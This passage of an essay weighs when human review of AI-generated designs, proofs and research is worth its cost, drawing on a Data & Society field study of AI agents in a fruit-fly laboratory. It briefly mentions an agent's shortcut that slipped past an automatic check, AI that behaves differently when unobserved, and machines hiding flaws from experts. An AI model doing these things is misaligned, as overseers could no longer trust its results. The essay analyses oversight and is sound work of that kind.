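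The need for human understanding is a stronger reason to keep people in the loop in mathematics than in drug design, because a patient can benefit from a molecule that nobody understands, but a theorem whose proof nobody can follow gives mathematicians much less of what they wanted. Even for drugs and aircraft, somebody needs to understand how the design system works and what its tests cover, though this doesn't require a person to read every design.

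Who decides what to study also matters. Narayanan calls automated peer review a "trap" because it would let AI systems steer research, though he is happy to automate the mundane parts. Some selection is unavoidable, because a referee who spent a week on each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need about 14 years to finish. Software could check the references and calculations in all of them, while mathematicians choose which ones to read carefully.

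### Is a person an independent check?

A person may notice a mistake that every AI reviewer misses, because people learn partly from building and repairing things. Human checks are therefore valuable when AI systems tend to make the same errors. They would matter even more if a system behaved differently when it could detect that nobody was checking.

However, people can easily lose their independence. An engineer who reads the AI's explanation first may follow the same reasoning to the same mistake. An engineer who asks another AI model to summarise the design may never see the detail that would have raised a doubt.

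Engineers can protect their independence by writing down what they expect before they see the answer. Someone experienced with brackets can estimate the largest stress by hand in a few minutes, perhaps to within a factor of two. That is accurate enough to catch a load that somebody entered in pounds instead of newtons, which makes the load about 4.4 times too small, but it won't reveal a small error.

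If the AI Futures Project is right that future machines could hide flaws from experts, experts will need more than independence to find them. People would need a reason to trust the machine itself, or a test whose result the machine couldn't predict or influence.

### Oversight in a biology laboratory

A weak human check can also be worse than admitting that nobody has checked. Suppose a reviewer catches 2 of the 20 defects in 1,000 designs, but managers believe the reviewer catches 16. They will expect 4 defects to remain when 18 actually remain, and they may cancel a test that would have found most of those 18.

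*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a study by Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh for the research institute Data & Society, examines how this happens in scientific work. They observed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test AI agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. They sat in on discussions, talked to the researchers about their work and followed particular failures. They also drew on interviews with people who build, use and study agents.

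In one task, an AI agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged the flies. Instead, it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and would have passed an automatic check. The researchers found the problem only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer. With a different fly, the result could have been badly wrong.

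Another kind of error was harder to see. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

The lead researcher could catch some mistakes by graphing the positions of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The legs move alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't alternate, something has already gone wrong. The check takes seconds and doesn't require understanding the agent's code, but it wouldn't reveal a shift of one frame.

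Reading everything an agent does is rarely practical. Passi and Singh describe a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents were farthest apart. The messages totaled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read, long enough for many people to answer the question themselves.

Passi and Singh argue that good oversight requires that people know what an agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, control what it may do, and can step in before a mistake spreads. They found that developers of the agents they observed concentrated on the last of these, and to some extent on control. A pause button is easy to add, but people can only use it well if they can tell when the agent needs to be stopped.

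The laboratory's researchers debated how much of the scientific method to put in the agent's prompt. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with few instructions, but its wrong assumptions were easier to see. If the researchers gave it detailed instructions, they risked doing the difficult part of the work themselves and then crediting the agent with it.

Passi and Singh recommend that developers let users click on any part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also want clearer controls for setting limits, and displays that show only what each user needs for the task. Organisations that use agents should insist on access to records and independent reviews, and decide in advance what counts as an incident. They should give reviewers enough time and training, and the authority to stop the work. Teams and organisations should also have their own review procedures, so that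 safety doesn't depend on one person.

These recommendations are sensible, but the study doesn't test whether they help people find more errors or measure how often agents fail. The laboratory was set up to test agents, so its researchers were probably more suspicious than most scientists would be. Researchers could next plant errors like the one-fly shortcut and compare how many of them people catch with and without the proposed tools.

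Passi and Singh also write that agents will always need human oversight because some failures will always occur. That doesn't follow, since people fail too. The case for human oversight depends on whether people catch failures that cheaper checks would miss, and the fruit-fly example shows only that they sometimes do. Still, a company can improve a weak human check, but it may find it hard to restart human review after an accident if it has dismissed its reviewers.

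### The cost of waiting

Human checks take time, and people can die while a good product is delayed. Suppose a new drug will save 2,000 lives a year if it is sound. In that case, a further three-month review would lead to 500 deaths that the drug would have prevented. If the drug has a hidden defect, it will save nobody and will kill 5,000 people before doctors stop using it. The review has a 50% chance of finding the defect.

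Let D be the lives lost by delaying a good drug, H the deaths from a defective one, and s the detection rate. The review saves more lives than it costs if the chance of a defect is above

q* = D / (D + s × H) = 500 / (500 + 0.50 × 5,000) ≈ 17%

If the chance of a defect is only 2%, the review saves 50 lives on average and costs 490. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Review saves lives if the chance of a defect is above |
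|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| The review delays the drug by one week | 1.5% |
| The drug would save 20 lives a year instead of 2,000 | 0.2% |
| The review finds only 10% of defects | 50% |

The example suggests that regulators should review the most valuable drugs quickly, for instance by reading results as they arrive instead of waiting for a complete application. It gives much less reason to hurry the review of a drug that adds little to existing treatments. Many AI-designed drugs could add little, because companies often choose targets that other drugs have already shown to work.

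The calculation also assumes that nothing else happens during the delay. In September 1960 the FDA received an application to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for better evidence of safety, including about nerve damage and use in pregnancy. Her requests were still holding up approval in late 1961, when doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects.

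Her case is a strong argument for human judgement, because she noticed that important data were missing. But part of the benefit came from waiting while patients in other countries took the risk. She would have learned much less by waiting if every other regulator had waited too.

### Rivals who check less

A company that checks carefully may lose to one that doesn't, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety and commercial success can go together. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has been the most cautious and has the best safety results. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its licence and closed. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe poor safety contributed to these failures.

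Three or four companies are too few to establish a general rule. Self-driving cars are also a favourable example for this argument, because crashes happen in public and a regulator can react within days. A company whose drug causes cancer after ten years, or whose parts crack after five, could win most of the market before anyone discovers the problem.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also lists industries in which companies did compete by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. In its account, these races ended when regulation made companies bear the cost of their poor safety. Competitive pressure is therefore a better reason to set rules for every company than to abandon a check that benefits the public.

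Such rules are easier to enforce for some products than for others. An airliner sold in Europe must meet European standards wherever its designers work, so a manufacturer gains little by moving to a country with weaker rules. No regulator has to approve a mathematical result or most scientific papers before other people use them. Rules for weapons are even harder to enforce, because a government that fears a rival may relax its own checks. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

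### Better uses for experts

Experts who spend all day reading routine designs have less time to decide what to build and to investigate difficult cases. Narayanan compares the change in people's work to the move from rowing boats to ships with engines. Engines took over the physical work, and crews specialised in navigating and running the ship. In AI research, he expects people to spend less time building systems and more time evaluating them.

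Suppose a firm has 1,000 designs, 20 of them defective, and can pay for 1,000 hours of expert time. If its engineers spend an hour on each design, they find 30% of the defects, or 6. They could instead spend 20 hours on each of the 50 designs for which the AI's confidence is lowest, and find 90% of the defects in those. If 15 of the defective designs are among the 50, the engineers will find 13 or 14. If only 5 are, they will find 4 or 5, fewer than if they had spent an hour on every design.

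Concentrating on hard cases therefore works if the firm can identify them. In this example, the AI has to pick out at least 7 of the 20 defective designs. The firm can test this by having engineers thoroughly check a random sample of the designs the AI was confident about.

People learn to judge hard cases by working on easy ones, so a firm that wants experts to concentrate on goals and exceptions will probably have to pay new engineers to do some routine work that a machine could do more cheaply.
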